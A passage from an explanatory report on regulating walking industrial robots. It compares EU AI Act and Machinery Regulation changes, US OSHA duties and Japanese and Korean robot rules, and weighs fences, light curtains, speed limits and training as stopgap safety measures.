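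The unions are right that the AI Act already had ways to limit duplication. The Omnibus mentions several, such as combining the AI risk assessment with an existing one. The unions are less convincing when they describe the change as a removal of protection, because the high-risk rules had not yet begun to apply to machinery. The Omnibus also postponed those rules to 2 August 2028 for the products that remain in Section A. If the Commission meets its deadline, the rules for machinery will not apply later than the rules for those products.

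The forklift example also understates what the Machinery Regulation requires. Manufacturers must make it possible to record safety-related decisions in self-evolving systems, which on the wide reading include the forklift's detector. But the regulation has no comparable rules on training data yet, so the record might show that the detector missed the person without showing why.

Workers could also lose a right to information, and that loss could last beyond 2028. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. It is not among the articles that the Commission has to carry over, which concern the AI system and its manufacturer. Unless national labour law has a similar rule, staff may have no right to learn that the robot in their aisle depends on a trained detector.

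### The United States

US federal law has no CE marking or general advance approval for industrial robots. The main duties fall on the employer that uses the robot. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces these duties through inspections, often after a complaint or an accident. It has no specific standard for robots.

OSHA's general machine guarding rule, 29 CFR 1910.212, requires employers to protect workers from hazards such as pinch points and rotating parts. This covers the hazards of a robot's arm joints better than the hazard of the robot falling over. For other hazards, OSHA can use the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires workplaces to be free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA then has to show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that a feasible remedy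 existed.

Voluntary consensus standards, such as the R15.06 series for industrial robots, can help show both. When a standard is missing, OSHA may therefore have more to prove after the sale in the United States, whereas in Europe the manufacturer has more to prove before it. The employer can still face enforcement. If the robot's manual warns that the robot may fall on people, that warning is evidence that the hazard was known.

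### Japan and South Korea

Article 150-4 of Japan's Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health requires employers to put up a fence or enclosure, or take a similar measure, where an operating industrial robot could endanger someone. Robots whose motors are all rated at 80 W or less are exempt. Since 2013, the labour ministry has also accepted work without a fence if a risk assessment shows that contact poses no danger, or if the robot and its installation conform to ISO 10218.

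A walking robot can hardly use the ISO 10218 option, because that standard does not cover the hazards that arise when the robot walks. The employer would have to rely on the risk assessment, and it is difficult to show "no danger" for a 66 kg robot that may fall on somebody.

South Korea's workplace safety rules are more specific. They require a fence at least 1.8 m high around industrial robots, or an alternative such as a light curtain where a fence is impossible. In 2023 the country also introduced its own safety certification for robots on public pavements, with limits of 500 kg and 15 km/h. This shows that a government can define a test for a new kind of machine before an international standard exists. China has chosen mandatory standards for humanoids, but these are still proposals.

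### What manufacturers do in the meantime

When standards are missing, the usual way to get a machine approved is to keep people away from it. Agility Robotics reported in November 2025 that its two-legged robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes at a warehouse of the logistics company GXO in Flowery Branch, Georgia. Digit moves totes from wheeled robots to a conveyor in a work cell separated from staff. The number is good evidence that Digit can do the job, but because the cell keeps people away, it is little evidence of how safe Digit would be in a shared aisle.

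The Siemens test cell likewise combines its light curtain with limits on the robot's route, speed and load. Each such restriction compensates for something the robot has not yet been shown to do reliably.

| Restriction | Missing function it stands in for | Cost in use |
|---|---|---|
| Solid fence with a locked gate | Stop and remain standing; fall away from people; detect people | No shared aisles, and a wait at every entry |
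| Light curtain around a large zone | Fall away from people; detect people | Floor space |
| Lower speed | Part of stopping and remaining standing | Longer carrying times |
| One fixed task in one hall | Refuse unassessed tasks; notice unfamiliar conditions | A new assessment for each new task or site |
| Software updates only during planned shutdowns | Stay disabled after a change until somebody has checked it | Later improvements, including safety fixes |
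| Trained staff only | Recognise children; part of keeping people out of the landing area | No customers or unescorted visitors |

A fence with a locked gate replaces more of the missing safety functions than any other measure. When someone asks to enter, the robot kneels and contactors cut its power before the gate unlocks. If the robot falls while kneeling, nobody is within reach. The safety of people outside depends on the fence, the lock and the contactors, all of which engineers can assess with existing methods. If staff enter ten times a shift and each entry stops the robot for two minutes, the robot loses 20 minutes of an eight-hour shift, or about 4%.

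A light curtain avoids the wait but needs far more room. Suppose the robot works in a 3 m by 1.5 m area, and the curtain has to be 3.4 m away so that the robot finishes falling before a person reaches it. With curtains on all four sides, the zone measures 9.8 m by 8.3 m, or 81 m². A fence strong enough to hold a falling robot would enclose only 4.5 m².

Reducing the speed has limited benefit. At 0.25 m/s, the robot can stop with a 15 kg box without taking another step, but a 10 m trip takes 40 seconds instead of 10. If the robot topples anyway, it hits the floor about as hard as before.

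Training is the weakest substitute. Staff can learn to keep their distance, but they cannot reliably step aside when the robot falls, because the fall lasts about a second. ISO 12100 also allows instructions only as a last resort. The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to be safe under reasonably foreseeable conditions, so the manufacturer has to expect people to walk past the robot if that is the shortest way to the canteen.

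Physical separation can also simplify approval in the EU. If the fence, the gate lock and the contactors protect everyone, the balance controller no longer ensures a safety function. The robot then probably stays out of Part A on either reading of "self-evolving", and the manufacturer can assess it without a third party. However, the role of fences is under discussion. In April 2026, France objected that the draft revision of ISO 12100 would allow alternatives to guards where these are impractical, although the Machinery Regulation requires physical barriers in certain cases.

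A fence also prevents the manufacturer from learning how the robot behaves near people, and that evidence is needed to remove the fence. The Omnibus partly addresses this by now letting member states allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery, under a framework that they first notify to the Commission. The tests must still comply with the Machinery Regulation, so a manufacturer could measure a learned detector's misses in a real warehouse only while another safeguard protects the staff.
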